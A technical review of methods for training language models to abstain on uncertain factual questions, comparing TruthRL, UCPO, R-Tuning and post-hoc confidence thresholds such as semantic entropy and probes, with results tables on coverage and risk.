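Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Unlike these rewards, the calibration rewards described earlier train the model's stated confidence, and a threshold outside the model determines whether it abstains.

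Zhang and colleagues trained three models on three datasets with $r$ set to $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$. Changing $r$ had little effect on how often the models answered, although in principle a developer could use it to get any desired coverage. In eight of the nine cases, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, it was 73.9% with $r = -0.5$ and 72.7% with the other two values.

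They also tried more extreme values with Qwen2.5 7B. At $r = -1$, where an abstention scores no more than an error, the model answered nearly everything. At $r = -0.9$, it should have declined only questions with less than a 5% chance of success, but coverage dropped abruptly. Further increases in $r$ changed little.

The training algorithm offers a likely explanation. TruthRL uses GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. If response $i$ earns $r_i$, its advantage is

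$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the model writes five responses to a question, two abstentions and three wrong answers, the advantages are about +1.22 for each abstention and −0.82 for each wrong answer. They are the same whether an abstention earns −0.9, 0 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. On questions that the model never gets right, any abstention reward above −1 therefore pushes it equally hard towards abstaining. The value of $r$ matters only if the five responses include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

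The formula also makes it hard for the model to recover from abstaining too much. If all five responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero, so nothing in the training signal favours answering, even if the model would often be right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also trace the collapse to a vanishing training signal. They find that the penalty for moving away from the starting model fades too.

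UCPO (2026) replaces the fixed advantage for abstaining with one that changes during training, to prevent the collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the resulting coverage was not always sensible. Qwen3-8B answered 41% of the PopQA questions, almost the same share as on the much easier TriviaQA (46%), and 72% of its PopQA answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran all three methods themselves, so each method's inventors might get better results with their own settings.

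Another approach is to train one model for several thresholds. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the training examples. The model answered 31% of the test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training. It should have answered more at 0.3, since a lower threshold is easier to exceed.

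Training on four thresholds mostly fixed the order, with coverage of 64% at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But both versions were sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75, coverage rose to about 93%. These results come from one small model and one training recipe, and the same method worked better on Qwen2.5 7B.

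### Answering better or abstaining better

A model trained to abstain can have a lower risk because it is better at withholding wrong answers, or because it answers more questions correctly, since the training also targets right answers. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects.

They first match coverage. If the trained model answers 727 of 1,000 questions, they score the answers of a comparison system and release its 727 highest-scoring ones. They then split the risk into parts. Let $c$ be the coverage, $r_0$ the share of questions that the starting model gets wrong without abstaining, and $N$ the total number of questions. The risk is

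$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1 - c}{c}\, G_{\text{dis}}$$

Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the $cN$ questions it answered. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Two systems built on it each answer 60 questions, and 32 of each system's 40 abstentions replace wrong answers, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.80 for both. The first system uses an outside threshold and leaves the model's answers unchanged, so 8 of its 60 answers are wrong, a risk of 13.3%. The second is a model trained to abstain. Its risk is lower, at 8.3%, only because training also corrected 3 of its 8 remaining errors, which makes $G_{\text{ans}}$ 3/60 =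 0.05.

The table shows distinguishing ability in percent at TruthRL's coverage, with $r = 0$. NQ stands for Natural Questions, and "Likelihood" is length-normalized likelihood over the answer's tokens. The "Random" column, derived from the published figures, shows what a system that abstains at random would score, which is $r_0$, the error rate of the starting model.

| Model | Dataset | Coverage | Random | Likelihood | P(True) | Semantic entropy | TruthRL |
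|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | NQ | 50.6 | 67 | 67.9 | 82.6 | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 19.7 | 80 | 78.9 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 72.7 | 40 | 43.8 | 75.4 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | NQ | 50.5 | 63 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 85.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 20.1 | 78 | 76.0 | 86.5 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 78.1 | 33 | 39.7 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
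| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 77.5 | 49 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 43.4 | 65 | 69.7 | 80.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 90.1 | 19 | 34.5 | 46.6 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Average | | 55.8 | 55 | 59.47 | 74.84 | 84.64 | 84.29 |

Semantic entropy, which needs ten extra samples per question but no training, was as good as TruthRL at choosing which answers to withhold. TruthRL still had a lower average risk (26.9% against 31.3%), because training had improved its answers. TruthRL's answering ability averaged 5.07 percentage points and was positive in all nine cases.

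In every row, P(True) was much better than likelihood but worse than semantic entropy. Likelihood was hardly better than abstaining at random. The risk with P(True) averages about 38%, seven points higher than with semantic entropy. These models reasoned before answering, but P(True) came from a separate prompt that contained only the question and the proposed answer.

### Training for accuracy first

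If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a threshold outside the model to decide when it should abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They train the model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then use a separate method to score confidence in its answers.

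The table gives the average risk, in percent, over the nine model-dataset pairs. Each row uses the coverage of the abstention-trained model named in the first column.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL, $r = 0.5$ | 28.08 | 31.40 | 27.46 | 25.95 |
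| TruthRL, $r = 0$ | 26.93 | 31.29 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| TruthRL, $r = -0.5$ | 27.33 | 30.97 | 26.97 | 25.88 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying an external threshold to the untrained model, so in these experiments their training was not worth the effort. TruthRL was more competitive, but averaged over its three rewards, its risk was 1.49 percentage points higher than that of TAPS with the probe and about the same as that of TAPS with semantic entropy (0.17 points higher).

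TAPS with the probe beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. All of its average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where TAPS's risk was 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models, TAPS's risk was slightly higher. The reason to choose TAPS is therefore that it does about as well as TruthRL and lets the operator change the coverage at any time.

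Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine cases, but for Llama 3.1 8B it often made P(True), likelihood and semantic entropy considerably worse at ranking answers. For the two Qwen models, the changes in ranking were mostly small. The probe's ranking suffered less because Zhang and colleagues trained a new probe after the model had changed. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, because the gain in accuracy usually outweighed the worse ranking.

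An operator can also add an outside threshold to an abstention-trained model, but only to make it more cautious, because there is no answer to release when the model has replied "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL and a probe on Qwen3-8B. The combination performed nearly identically to TAPS on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions and PopQA, it sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS at low coverage, so abstention training may still help on those datasets.

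All these results come from testing models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Zhang and colleagues trained the models and fitted the probes separately for each dataset, which favors probes because they tend to do worse on unfamiliar questions. Zhang and colleagues did not test long answers, questions with retrieved documents, or tasks that take many steps.

### Commercial models that may decline

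In Zong and colleagues' baseline tests, the prompt simply let a model answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all PopQA questions.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45.3 | 51.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | May decline | 22.6 | 6.4 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 55.5 | 44.4 | 0.1 |
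| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May decline | 47.5 | 22.9 | 29.6 |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini answered almost every question when they weren't allowed to decline, and about half of their answers were wrong. When allowed to decline, GPT-5 mini avoided seven eighths of its errors but lost half of its right answers. Gemini lost far fewer right answers but still made half of its errors. Allowing GPT-5 mini to decline is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than half the credit for a right one. For Gemini, the threshold is about 37% of that credit. The same prompt made Llama 3 8B useless, because it declined 99.8% of the questions.

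These are the smaller, cheaper models of their families, and PopQA is a hard test for a model that can't look anything up. Kalai and colleagues tested their scoring rule on four larger, frontier models. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored lower than they would have by never answering. Under this rule, that can happen only if the share of their answers that were right was below the threshold, so more than one in ten of their answers were wrong even when the prompt called for at least 90% certainty.
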